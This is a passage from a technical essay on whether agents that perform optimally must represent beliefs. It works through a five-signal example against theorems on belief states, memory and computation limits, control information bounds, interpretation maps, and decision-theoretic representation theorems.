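Nayebi also proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same evaluation must have matching memories, up to a relabeling, if neither memory makes any distinction beyond what the confident bets require. How much the agents must share depends on the tests. After five signals, with fair bets on the state and a margin γ of 0.2, the confident bets distinguish only histories in which A leads from those in which B leads, so each memory contains one bit. If γ is raised to 0.25, the theorem's conditions cannot all hold in this example. A one-signal lead for A and a one-signal lead for B then both count as unconfident, so a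 minimal memory has to merge them, and an agent that merges them has substantial regret.

The largest assumption is that the agent does well on the family of bets. An agent that learned only the original five-signal game has never chosen between a lottery and a bet on A, and being right 83.7% of the time in that game is no evidence that it would choose well. The theorem requires low regret on the tests, which someone has to measure or assume. Nayebi states that what an agent must represent depends on which tests it has to do well on. The premise may be reasonable for a very general agent, since such an agent presumably does well on many kinds of question about what will happen next. But the conclusion then depends largely on the agent's generality, and not on the belief-state theorem.

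Nayebi counts any function of the history as memory if the agent's choices depend on the history only through that function. The raw history qualifies, so an agent that stores all the signals has no aliased mass and trivially satisfies the no-aliasing theorem. So does a network that can reread its whole input at each step, even if it extracts nothing from that input until someone offers a bet.

The threshold theorem's conditions are harder to meet without calculating probabilities, but a table can still meet them. With 32 possible histories and ten lotteries, an agent needs 320 stored answers to choose optimally on every threshold bet about the state. An observer could use those answers to estimate the probability of A to within 0.05 after any history, although no entry in the table is a probability. Nayebi counts any internal mechanism that is "sufficient to determine (or approximate) the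 test probabilities" as a predictive world model, so the table qualifies. A reader who takes "world model" to mean something the agent calculates with would probably disagree.

Tables become impractical as the number of tests grows. There are 256 events about the next three signals, and an agent that uses a table needs 81,920 entries to handle a bet on any of them, against any of the ten lotteries, after any of the 32 histories. An agent that stores the lead and the reliability of the signals could calculate all these answers from those two numbers. The regret bounds apply equally to both agents, because they do not depend on how much storage or computation an agent uses.

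## Whether limits on memory and computation lead to belief tracking

The gap between 81,920 stored answers and two stored numbers suggests another argument that sufficiency leads agents to represent beliefs. No physical agent can store a separate response to every long history, so a capable agent has to summarize, and the belief is a compact summary that keeps everything the agent needs. Wentworth's requirement that storage carry a penalty is one version of this premise. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments, and that this is provable under plausible conditions.

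### How much the belief compresses

The five-signal game can be extended to n signals, each still correct with probability 0.7, with n odd to prevent ties. There are then 2ⁿ histories but only n + 1 beliefs, one for each possible number of A-signals. An optimal agent needs just (n + 3)/2 memory states, the fewest possible, because it can stop counting A-signals once they make up a majority of the n signals.

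| Signals | Histories | Beliefs at the end | Fewest memory states for optimal play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 12 | 7 |
| 21 | 2.1 million | 22 | 12 |
| 51 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 52 | 27 |
| 101 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 102 | 52 |

With 101 signals, storing the raw history takes 101 bits, the belief 7 and the capped count 6. Nearly all the saving comes from discarding the order of the signals, which tracking the belief already does, so this is the strongest case for the resource argument.

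But this depends on the signals being equally reliable. Suppose the five signals are correct with probabilities 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, in that order. An A from the last signal now counts for more than an A from the first, and all 32 histories lead to different beliefs, so an agent that keeps the exact belief has to distinguish as many cases as one that keeps the raw record. The optimal answer still takes only two values, and after four signals the 16 beliefs fall into three groups, with the beliefs in each group sharing a best plan.

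Outside textbooks, evidence surely varies in strength in most cases. The exact belief then often has as many possible values as the history, so by that measure it is no more compact. An agent that can tolerate some error can compress the belief by rounding it. But the rounded belief is no longer the sufficient statistic from the theorem, and how the agent should round depends on its task.

### What scarce memory favors

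When memory is scarce, an agent does best to keep the coarsest summary that still supports good actions. In the game with 101 signals, for example, an agent can track only which side is ahead and by how much, and commit permanently to an answer once either side leads by eight. This takes 17 memory states, for leads from −8 to 8, and the agent is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.999% for the majority of all 101 signals. The same 17 states work for a thousand signals or a million, while the number of exact beliefs keeps growing.

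Fox and Tishby (2012), in *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs*, build a theory of such agents for problems where, as in the five-signal game, actions do not change the state of the world. They call it unrealistic to require an agent to keep exact beliefs, since there can be a lot to remember and not all of it is equally useful. Their agent has one limit on how much information passes from its old memory to its new one and another on how much it takes in from its senses. It looks for the memory that lets it perform best within those limits.

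The solution for a single step is a rule for choosing the next memory state at random. An agent that pays γ for each unit of information moves to memory state m with probability proportional to

q̄(m) · exp(−expected cost of m / γ)

where q̄(m) is how often it uses m overall. Fox and Tishby let the memory state stand for the action, so the rule applies directly to naming A or B. Treat the five signals as one observation, let a wrong answer cost 1, and set γ to 0.2, which comes to about 0.14 per bit. After a lead of five or three, the agent goes with the majority about 99% of the time. After a lead of one, it does so only 88% of the time, because getting a close call right is not worth the full price. Its accuracy falls from 83.7% to 81.0%, and its memory carries 0.72 bits about the signals instead of 1.

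So an agent that is penalized for every bit ends up with a noisy vote. An observer can still calculate the posterior given the agent's memory state, and Fox and Tishby describe finite-state controllers in this way. But an observer can do this for any memory, and the result is generally a cruder distribution than the belief given the full history. For the agent that counts A-signals and stops counting at three, the posterior probability of A in the state "three or more" is 0.837, whether the signals were unanimous or split three to two.

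### What exact beliefs cost to compute

Limits on computation work against tracking the exact belief more directly. In each update, the agent computes every state's new probability by summing over all the states, so the work grows with the square of the number of states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe the world. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million states, and one update takes about a trillion multiplications if the agent exploits no special structure.

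The list of probabilities can also be much longer than the history it summarizes. After fifteen two-valued signals about this world of twenty features, the record takes up fifteen bits, while the belief written out state by state takes up about a million numbers. The agent could work out the belief from the record and its model, so the list adds no information, but storing it in this format takes far more memory.

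If the twenty features are independent and each signal concerns only one of them, twenty probabilities describe the whole belief. But a single signal about two features together can make them dependent. Suppose two features are each equally likely to be yes or no, and the agent learns for certain that they match. Each is still equally likely to be yes or no, but they can no longer differ. An agent that stores only one probability per feature can't record this, so it must either keep a bigger table or lose the connection.

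Choosing the best action is harder still. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that optimal planning with hidden states is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that no algorithm solves PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time. When the agent can see the state, planning takes only polynomial time.

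Their more relevant result here is that an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory as it runs, even if a designer spends unlimited effort in advance. In problems whose states are listed one by one, updating the belief takes little computation, at most the square of the number of states per step. So an agent could have the exact belief at every moment and still have no efficient way of finding the optimal action. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* proves outright that the optimal policy cannot be computed in polynomial time when the controller lacks complete information about the state, or when the description of the system is very succinct.

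These are worst-case results, and the five-signal game shows that particular problems can be very easy. But the results still weaken one step of the resource argument, which assumes an agent that is both optimal and short of resources. In general, such an agent probably doesn't exist. A real agent has to give up some performance, and the belief-state theorem doesn't imply that tracking a belief is the best use of limited memory and computation.

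Limiting the size of the policy changes the problem again. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best policy that has a short description and runs for a finite number of steps is NP^PP-complete. NP^PP lies inside PSPACE and theorists generally believe it is smaller, but its hardest problems are still intractable in the worst case. The best small policy also differs from a compressed version of the best policy, so a designer looking for a small policy has no reason to begin with the belief.

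### Program length

The third resource is the length of the agent's program, which gives the strongest argument against lookup tables. This argument is part of a wider debate about whether systems that behave like agents also have the structure of agents. *Agent structure problem*, by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, sets out the conjecture that they probably do. The standard counterexample is a lookup table, like the one with 32 rows.

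*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how short a lookup table can be. A program counts as a table if it stores some encoding of every input and output and searches the list for a match. The shortest encoding gives common entries shorter codes, and its total length is the number of entries times the entropy of their frequencies. A program that computes the outputs directly has the same length however many inputs one tests. So if a program gives correct outputs on more inputs than a table of its length could hold, it is not a table.

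In the game with n signals, the table has 2ⁿ inputs, each appearing once, and 2ⁿ output entries, which take only two values. The formula therefore gives 2ⁿ × (n + 3) bits. That is 256 bits for five signals, about 50 million for 21 and about 10¹⁷ for 51, while a program that counts takes a few lines in every case.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a table may be the shorter program when there are few inputs. If the agent lists its answers in a fixed order, it does not need to store the inputs, and the five-signal table shrinks to 32 bits, probably less than any program that counts. One commenter proposed a program that transforms the input before looking up the result, and suggested that only the number of distinct outputs limits the size of such a table. The post's author agreed that this is the relevant limit for ruling out tables anywhere inside a program. The signal game has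 only two outputs, so this limit does not rule out any tables there.

Ruling out a table also leaves open what the program does instead. For 21 signals, these agents all answer optimally:

| Agent | Length of its program | Most it must store | Work when the last signal arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the sequence in a table | About 50 million bits | 21 bits | One lookup |
| Keeps all the signals and counts at the end | A few lines | 21 bits | 21 additions |
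| Keeps a running lead | A few lines | 5 bits | One addition |
| Counts A-signals and stops at 11 | A few lines | 4 bits | At most one addition |
| Updates the probability of A by Bayes' rule | A few lines and the number 0.7 | At least 5 bits | Two multiplications and a division |

A limit on program length excludes only the lookup table. It doesn't restrict memory, so it allows the agent that stores every signal. A limit on memory favors the capped count. A limit on answering time allows the table but counts against the agent that leaves all its work to the end. None of the three favors the agent that computes with probabilities. That would change if the reliability varied from game to game or the agent faced many kinds of bet, since a short program would then need a general rule for weighing evidence. But the need for that rule would come from the variety of tasks, and the limit on length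 would only stop the agent from memorizing an answer for each case.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* uses program length to show that a successful regulator probably carries information about its world. It measures the complexity of an output by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let Δ be the number of bits by which switching the regulator on reduces the complexity of the world's output. Let M be the number of bits by which a description of the world's program gets shorter given the regulator's program, or vice versa. The regulator "contains a model" if M is positive. The prior weight of a program halves with every extra bit of length. The theorem is that, given the observed output, the posterior weight of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). The paper concludes that when Δ is large, a small M is exponentially unlikely.

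An off switch casts doubt on this conclusion. Suppose a noisy machine produces a complicated output, and the regulator holds down its off switch, so the output becomes a row of zeros. Δ is then large, but the regulator's program is only a few bits long, so it can share at most a few bits with the machine. The theorem gives this pair a tiny weight, but it also gives every rival explanation a tiny weight, because any world with a complicated unregulated output needs a long program. Among these explanations, the one with the shortest joint description gets the most weight, and a regulator that holds down a switch adds almost nothing to the description of the machine. The bound on single pairs therefore does not seem to support the claim about what is probable overall. The argument is stronger if the regulator's program is already known to be long, a case the paper discusses separately.

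Even when M is large, it does not measure a belief, because it compares two fixed programs and a belief changes with each observation. *The Algorithmic Regulator* states that it does not claim to find a replica of the world inside the regulator, and that a regulator only behaves "as if" it were minimizing complexity. The quantities are also uncomputable, so anyone applying the result has to use the output length of an ordinary compression program instead.

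### Information needed for control

One bound from control theory concerns what the agent knows during a single episode. It first appeared in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, and Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a second proof. A system starts in a random state X, a controller chooses an action C, and the two determine a final state. The controller tries to make the final state predictable, that is, to reduce its entropy. A controller that chooses without any information about X is open-loop, like a hand brake. One whose choice depends on X is closed-loop. The theorem is

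entropy reduction ≤ (best open-loop reduction) + I(X; C)

where the open-loop term is the largest reduction that any fixed action could achieve from any starting distribution, and I(X; C) is the number of bits the action carries about the initial state.

The proof treats a closed-loop controller that has picked an action as an open-loop controller facing the posterior distribution of X given that action. No single action can lower the entropy of that distribution by more than the open-loop maximum. Averaging over actions, the final entropy given C is at least the initial entropy given C minus the open-loop maximum. Ignoring C cannot lower the final entropy, so the same lower bound holds without conditioning on C. Subtracting this bound from the initial entropy of X gives the theorem, since the entropy of X minus its entropy given C is I(X; C).

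In Touchette and Lloyd's running example, X is one bit and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so every bit of reduction requires a bit of information. The five-signal game fits this example if the agent tries to leave the state in A instead of naming it, and flips it whenever most signals point to B. The final state is then A with probability 0.837, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.642 bits. The action must therefore carry at least 0.358 bits about the initial state, and it carries exactly that. The belief carries 0.447 bits, so optimal control uses only part of what the signals reveal, and the theorem requires only that part.

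*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* treats the bound as a selection theorem, in which a controller that beats every blind policy by some number of bits must have at least that many bits of information about its environment. The post suggests that such information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. In its main example, a computer draws a random five-bit string, the player enters another, and the output is all zeros if the two match and the computer's string otherwise. The lowest output entropy a player can reach is 4.94 bits without seeing any of the computer's string, 4.85 after seeing one bit of it, 4.63 after seeing two, and zero after seeing all five. A player who sees all five and always enters the opposite string has the maximum 5 bits of information but does worse than the best blind player.

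In the post, earplugs are an example of good control with no information, and noise-cancelling headphones are an example of control that depends on information. If something like earplugs is available, the agent doesn't need to know anything. When the bound does require information, it sets a minimum number of bits correlated with the initial state. It doesn't determine what else the bits represent or whether they take the form of a distribution.

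### Whether trained networks are short of memory

The resource argument applies only to a system that is constrained by its limits. A recurrent network has a fixed amount of memory, but that amount can be large. A network that carries 64 numbers of 16 bits each has 1,024 bits, in principle enough to record 1,024 two-valued signals in full. A trained network probably could not use every bit reliably, but its memory is still more than large enough for the five-signal game. The limit matters for histories much longer than the memory, where it forces the network to merge some histories but does not determine which ones.

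Ordinary training also scores a network only on errors or rewards, so using less memory does not improve its score. Fox and Tishby get compressed memories by adding a penalty on information, and even then compression is hard to reach. Their one-step problem has a single optimum, which their algorithm always finds. The problem over many steps has many local optima, because remembering something now is less useful if a later step will discard it, and there is no benefit in preserving at a later step what an earlier one has dropped. A learning procedure that improves the memory step by step can therefore settle on a poor one.

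Sinha and Mahajan's recurrent networks support the same conclusion, since they did better in larger grid worlds once training penalized memories that predict badly. The number of inputs that large models handle is a reason to think otherwise. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* notes, in a reply to a commenter, that a language model faces more possible sentences than it could store, so if it responds well across that range it must be doing something other than looking up whole inputs. This is a good argument that training produces some general procedure, but it reveals little about the size of the network's internal state at any moment.

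Transformers weaken the memory premise further. They can reread their input, so within the maximum input length there is no bottleneck between early data and late decisions, and the two-stage condition in Wentworth's theorem fails. A transformer is limited by the size of its weights and the fixed number of layers it applies at each step, which correspond to program length and run time. It may still compute a running summary to save computation, since later steps can reuse earlier results. However, a system that has to continue past its maximum input length must carry something forward, perhaps written notes, and the memory limit applies to those notes.

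Experiments that decode beliefs from a network's internal activity are only indirect evidence of compression, because a network that kept every signal and also calculated the belief would pass the same test. To show that training had compressed the history, an experimenter would have to find that the network's internal state had lost some information about it. For example, the state might be the same after A, A, B as after B, A, A, so that nobody could tell from it which signal came first.

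## What it takes for a policy to represent a belief

An agent that keeps a running count of A-signals minus B-signals holds the value 3 after four A-signals and one B-signal. An observer who knows that signals are correct 70% of the time can convert this into a probability of 0.927 for A. Whether the agent itself represents that probability depends on what we require of a representation. Researchers use several requirements, often without stating which, and some are much easier to meet than others.

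### Five criteria

Let m be the agent's memory state and b the belief, here the probability of A given the history. A decoder is a rule g, supplied by an observer, that turns a memory state into a probability.

- The belief is recoverable if some decoder gives g(m) = b after every history that can occur. This means that the agent never aliases two histories with different beliefs.
- The belief is simply readable if the decoder also belongs to a restricted class that the observer fixes in advance. The usual class is linear. The memory state is a list of numbers, and g multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant.
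- The memory updates as a belief if, whenever an observation o moves the agent from m to m′, g(m′) is what Bayes' rule gives when applied to g(m) and o.
- The agent uses the belief if editing the memory, so that g gives p′ instead of p, makes the agent act from then on as would be best at p′.
- The belief is general if the same memory and the same decoder account for the agent's choices across a family of tasks with different payoffs.

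The criteria are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, though later ones do not always imply earlier ones. For example, a belief may update correctly and guide action even if no linear decoder can read it.

Recoverability is too weak a criterion because it doesn't limit how much of the computation the decoder does. A stored history always meets it, since the decoder can compute the belief from the history using Bayes' rule. A tape recorder next to the agent would also meet it, even if the tape were encrypted, because the decoder may include the key.

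The update criterion does not exclude the tape recorder. Suppose the tape holds the history h and the decoder gives the belief b(h). When signal o arrives, the tape holds h followed by o, and the decoder gives the belief after both, which is the result of applying Bayes' rule to b(h) and o. The same argument works for any memory that changes step by step and from which the true belief can always be recovered. The criterion adds something beyond recoverability only when the observer does not know the true belief, or tests the memory on inputs outside the agent's usual environment.

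### Four agents that play equally well

The following agents all get the five-signal problem right 83.7% of the time:

- The recording agent writes each signal into one of five cells, +1 for A and −1 for B, and adds up the cells at the end.
- The table agent follows a branching plan with 63 numbered positions, 31 for waiting and 32 with a fixed answer. It remembers only its position number, and the numbering is arbitrary.
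- The counting agent keeps the running lead of A-signals over B-signals.
- The Bayesian agent stores the reliability 0.7 and the current probability of A, and applies Bayes' rule to each signal.

| Criterion | Recording agent | Table agent | Counting agent | Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearly readable | Yes, as log-odds | No, unless each position has its own cell | Yes, as log-odds | Yes, as a probability |
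| Updates as a belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs an edit can produce | Those that some record produces | Those that some record produces | One for each whole-number lead | Any probability |
| What a new lottery requires | A rule for weighing the record | 32 more answers | One more threshold | The lottery's odds |

The linear test does not separate an agent that stores the raw record from one that stores the count. The log-odds of A, log(b / (1 − b)), are 0.847 times the lead, and the lead is the sum of the five cells, so a linear decoder can read the log-odds exactly from either. The best linear decoder of the probability from the lead gives 0.62, 0.87 and 1.11 at leads of one, three and five, where the true values are 0.70, 0.93 and 0.99. It still accounts for about 95% of the variance across games, so an experimenter could easily report it as a success. A fair experiment therefore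 has to compare decoding from the agent's memory with decoding from its raw input. When the hidden state can change between signals, the belief is generally not a weighted sum of past signals, and then linear readability is better evidence that the agent has done some of the computation.

The table agent's score depends only on how it encodes its position. If the positions are numbered arbitrarily, no linear function of the number gives the right probabilities. But if each position has its own cell, which holds 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise, every function of the position is linear in the cells. The observer uses the probability at each position as that cell's weight, so the number 0.927 is in the decoder and not in the agent.

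Editing the memory distinguishes the agents better, but only if the edits do more than swap one history's memory for another's. All four agents pass the swapping test, because an agent that saw A, A, A, A, B and receives the memory left by B, B, B, B, A will answer "B", whatever the memory consists of. A harder test is to give the agent a belief before the game that no signal has produced, such as a probability of 0.2 for A. The best policy is then to answer "A" only after at least four A-signals, because three A-signals and two B-signals raise the probability only to 0.37.

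To change the Bayesian agent's starting belief from 0.5 to 0.2, one overwrites the stored number, and every later update and answer is right. The counting agent can start from −2, which corresponds to a belief of 0.155 rather than 0.2 but leads to the same answers. The recording agent doesn't store a starting belief. In the table agent, one has to find the ten rows with exactly three A-signals and change the answer in each.

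An agent can also contain a readable belief that it doesn't use. Suppose the table agent also calculates the probability of A in a spare cell that affects none of its answers. A decoder would find the probability there, and the probability would update correctly, but editing the cell would not change the agent's answers.

The agents differ in how much one must add for them to handle new tasks. Suppose that after the signals each agent must choose between a bet on A and a lottery that wins with probability 0.9. The counting agent needs a new threshold, a lead of at least 3, and someone who knows that signals are 0.7 reliable has to supply it. The Bayesian agent needs only the lottery's odds. If the reliability changes to 0.6, the Bayesian agent needs one new number for all possible lotteries, while the counting agent needs new thresholds. On this criterion the count is a partial belief, because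 it records the weight of evidence but the agent cannot convert that weight into odds for bets it was not prepared for.

The agent that counts A-signals and stops at three is also optimal, but it fails all five criteria. Its last state corresponds to several beliefs, so the belief can't be recovered from its memory. The memory also doesn't update the way a belief should. Below three, a B-signal doesn't change the count, although Bayes' rule lowers the probability of A. Once the count reaches three, neither signal changes it.

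### Interpretation maps

All the criteria so far compare the agent with the true belief, which requires knowing the environment. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, drop that requirement. They describe a physical system as a machine with internal states, inputs, and a possibly random rule for changing state when an input arrives. To interpret the machine, an observer supplies a model and an interpretation map ψ. The model consists of hidden states and the probabilities with which they change and produce inputs. The map assigns to each machine state a probability distribution over the hidden states.

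The interpretation is consistent if interpreting and updating commute. That is, letting the machine process an input and then applying ψ has to give the same distribution as applying ψ first and then using Bayes' rule. When the hidden state h never changes and input s moves the machine from state y to y′, the condition is

ψ(h | y) · φ(s | h) = Pr(s | y) · ψ(h | y′)

where φ(s | h) is the probability of s under the model if the hidden state is h, and Pr(s | y) is the sum of the left-hand side over all h. For the counting agent with a lead of 1, ψ gives A a probability of 0.7. If an A-signal arrives, the left-hand side for A is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the sum over A and B is 0.58. Dividing gives 0.845, which is exactly what ψ assigns to a lead of 2.

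Virgo and colleagues use almost the same machine as an example, with signals that are correct with probability 0.75. The probability of the favored hypothesis at a lead of k is 1 / (1 + 3⁻ᵏ). (The formula printed in the paper has the two hypotheses the wrong way round and an extra factor of one half.)

The count has many other consistent interpretations, one for each reliability r an observer might choose, because

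ψ(A | d) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r)ᵈ)

satisfies the condition whatever r is. A lead of 3 therefore does not stand for any particular probability. Virgo and colleagues accept this, since the machine's internal dynamics alone cannot show which interpretation is right. They also accept that the attributed beliefs may be wrong about the real world, as long as they change consistently.

The same machine can even be interpreted as having beliefs about different things. Another of their machines keeps separate counts of the two inputs, each starting at 1. It can be interpreted as estimating the unknown bias of a coin. After four A's and one B, the counts are 5 and 2, and the expected chance of A on the next toss is 5/7, or 0.71. But Virgo and colleagues show that this machine also inherits the other machine's interpretation, because its counts determine the difference between them. On that interpretation,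 it is deciding between two possible coins, one with a 0.75 chance of A and one with 0.25, and is 96% sure that it has the first. A stored history inherits both interpretations in the same way, because one can calculate the counts from it.

The condition does rule out some interpretations. It depends only on which transitions are possible, so a machine that may move from any state to any other on any input has only trivial interpretations, which assign the same belief to every state. The counter that stops at three has no useful interpretation as weighing independent signals about a fixed hidden state, because a B-signal leaves its state unchanged and so would have to leave the attributed belief unchanged too.

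An observer who can freely choose the hidden states can get around this restriction for any deterministic machine. The observer can define the hidden state as a copy of the machine's memory, which changes by the same rule as inputs arrive at random, and interpret the machine as always certain of that state. This interpretation is consistent and assigns different beliefs to different memory states, but those beliefs are only about the machine itself. So an interpretation counts as evidence of a belief about A and B only if the observer fixes the hidden states, and preferably the model, before looking at the machine.

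Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions to the idea of a consistent interpretation map. A system has an interpretation as solving a POMDP if it has a consistent interpretation map for the hidden states and always takes the action that is optimal for the belief the map assigns. They show that such a system acts as well as one whose states literally are belief states. The action only has to be optimal under the attributed model, so a system that performs badly in the real world can qualify. The system never has to observe a reward, because the reward is part of the interpretation.

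Including the actions only partly narrows the choice. If the counting agent's goal is to name the true state, its answers are optimal for any reliability above one half that the observer assumes. If the observer assumes a reliability below one half, the same answers are optimal for an agent that wants to name the wrong state. Any observer who attributes both beliefs and goals from the same behavior can offset a change in one with a change in the other in this way.

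### A model for every good regulator

The 2025 theorem of Virgo and colleagues uses a simpler interpretation map, which assigns each agent state a set of possible environment states, without probabilities.

The agent and its environment are both deterministic. At each step, the agent's state x determines an action, and the environment moves from state y to y′ and produces a sensor value s, which moves the agent to x′. The observer's good set G contains the pairs (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set R of pairs lies inside G and is forward-closed, meaning that a pair in R always leads to a pair in R.

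The list for agent state x contains every environment state y for which (x, y) is in R. The belief updates consistently if, after the agent acts and senses s, its new list includes every environment state that could have followed from a state on the old list and produced s. The new list may also contain other states, so the agent may forget information.

To prove this, suppose y is on the agent's list in state x, so that (x, y) is in R. The pair moves to (x′, y′), which is also in R because R is forward-closed. So y′ is on the list for x′, which is all that consistency requires. The same steps work in reverse. Virgo and colleagues also treat the good set as a list, for each agent state, of the environment states the agent wants. The theorem is then that an agent is a good regulator if and only if, on this reading, it has consistent beliefs and always believes that its goal is met.

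The five-signal example shows how far such beliefs can be from the posterior. The problem becomes deterministic if the environment's state includes a list of all five signals, drawn in advance. Suppose the agent stores its lead and the number of signals so far, and the good set excludes only the pairs in which the agent has given a wrong answer. The agent sometimes fails, but the theorem requires only that some starting points never lead to failure. The largest possible R contains exactly the pairs that end in a right answer.

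After A, A, A, the majority can no longer change, so R pairs the agent's memory only with environments in which the state is A. The observer therefore treats the agent as certain that the state is A, although the probability is 0.927. After A, A, B, the list contains the environments where the state is A and at least one of the two remaining signals is A, plus the environment where the state is B and both remaining signals are B. In effect, the agent believes from the start that most of its signals will be right, which is false in 16.3% of games. A list of possibilities cannot represent evidence that only makes one state more likely. If the list instead kept every environment that the signals so far leave open, it would never exclude A or B, because any sequence can occur in either state.

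Virgo and colleagues expect that an extension to possibilistic systems, in which more than one next state can follow, would be straightforward. They call the extension to random systems with probabilities "not obvious", and the POMDPs of the belief-state theorem are systems of this kind.

The model can also be trivial, as it is for any agent with a single state, such as the doorstop that Virgo and colleagues use as an example. The theorem covers a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects too, but the beliefs attributed to the detective would change with the evidence, much as one expects the detective's real beliefs to. They think the difference lies in how closely an agent's state is intertwined with its environment's, but they do not yet have a measure of this. They also reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that an engineer should always begin by building a model.

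The observer must also choose where the agent ends and the environment begins, what counts as success, and which regulating set R to use. A different R gives different beliefs. The theorem does not require the observer's model to be the simplest or most useful one.

The theorem is an equivalence, so if we already know that the agent regulates successfully, we learn nothing more about it from being told that it has a model in this sense. In particular, the theorem gives no reason to expect that a decoder would find the beliefs in the agent, or that editing the agent's memory would change its behavior in any particular way.

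### Acting as if one had credences

Decision theorists have long dealt with a similar gap. Representation theorems, like those of Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, start from an agent's preferences among bets and other options. If the preferences meet certain axioms, such as transitivity (preferring x to y and y to z implies preferring x to z), then some pair of probability and utility functions exists for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. For example, if a person would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows, the probability function makes rain more probable than snow. These probabilities are called credences, or degrees of belief.

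The theorem shows that the agent acts as if it had these credences. Nayebi's threshold bets work on the same principle, and they can be used to attribute accurate probabilities to an agent that looks up each of its 320 answers in a table. Some philosophers go further and hold that to have credences is just to have preferences that fit such a representation.

Lyle Zynda objected in 2000 that being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them, because the same preferences fit other representations too. Suppose we measure the Bayesian agent's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, with c = 1 + 9p. After four A-signals and one B-signal, its confidence is 9.34 in A and 1.66 in B. These add up to 11, so they aren't probabilities. But if the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its confidence minus 1 and picks the option with the highest total, it makes the same choices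 as before, because each total is nine times the expected utility. Choices alone therefore cannot show that the agent has probabilities rather than these other numbers.

Zynda saw two ways to resolve this problem. One is to treat credences as a useful description, or as mere comparisons of what the agent finds more likely, in which case the choice of numbers doesn't matter. The other is to hold that credences are real and give some further reason, such as simplicity, for thinking the probabilistic representation is the true one.

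One reply is that the two scales differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft that expands on Zynda's example, frames the question for realists as whether such alternatives are different psychological models or notational variants of one model. The scale from 1 to 10 seems to be a notational variant, since a fixed formula converts one number into the other in every environment. The counting agent's lead is a harder case. Converting a lead of 3 into a probability requires information about how reliable the signals are, which the agent does not have, so the lead and a credence differ by more than their units.

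Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, consider several versions of the claim that representation theorems show what degrees of belief are, and argue that each is either inaccurate or uninteresting. Roughly, if "degree of belief" has its ordinary meaning, the numbers a theorem constructs from someone's preferences need not match that person's degrees of belief. If the phrase just means whatever the theorem constructs, they match only by definition. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this also undermines the usual argument from these theorems to the rule that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, adopts the first point, that nothing in a representation theorem indicates that the probabilities it constructs correspond to the agent's degrees of belief.

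The belief-state theorem supports even less than a representation theorem does. A representation theorem starts from preferences over a very rich set of options, which can be enough to determine a single probability function. Optimal play in one decision problem usually determines much less. In the five-signal game, it is consistent with more than one probability function.

### Realists and interpretationists

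Interpretationists about belief hold that to have beliefs is to be well described as having them. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, if the four agents behave alike across all the relevant tasks, it is a mistake to ask which of them really believes that A has a probability of 0.927. People have long attributed beliefs to each other successfully without access to anyone's brain, and a theory on which those attributions had to wait for neuroscience would be odd. Interpretationists can also avoid trivial cases such as a doorstop, because attributing beliefs to it gives us no predictions that a simpler description does not.

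A realist holds that a belief is an internal state that causes the agent's behavior in a characteristic way. The realist's best argument is that agents with the same behavior so far can differ in what they will do next. The table agent has no entry for a sixth signal, while the counting agent and the Bayesian agent still respond correctly. An interpretationist can reply that this is also a difference in behavior, if one counts what the agents would do in situations that have not come up. This reply is fair and brings the two views much closer together. They still disagree about agents that would behave alike in every situation, such as a Bayesian agent and an astronomically large table, but such tables exist only in thought experiments.

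For anyone trying to predict a trained system, then, the practical question is which evidence to collect. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for looking inside when the system is a large language model (LLM), a network trained to predict text. A researcher can't pay a language model for good forecasts, and it's unclear whether the model has stable preferences to build credences from. They also describe the models' behavior as limited, which has become less true as developers run them as agents on long tasks. On the other hand, a researcher can read and edit every number in the network. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

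- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: they roughly obey logic or the laws of probability, and rephrasing a sentence does not change them.
- Uniformity: the same decoder works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in a way appropriate to belief, to produce its output.

Accuracy alone is not enough, because on any set of settled questions many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence alone is not enough either, because the sentences that most people in some group believe, or that would be true in some other possible world, can also form a coherent set. The two criteria complement each other, since coherence can be tested on questions whose answer nobody knows, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Uniformity would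 let a researcher read beliefs on subjects that were not used to build the decoder. In the five-signal example, it excludes a table agent that plays the game about several questions with a separate arbitrary numbering for each.

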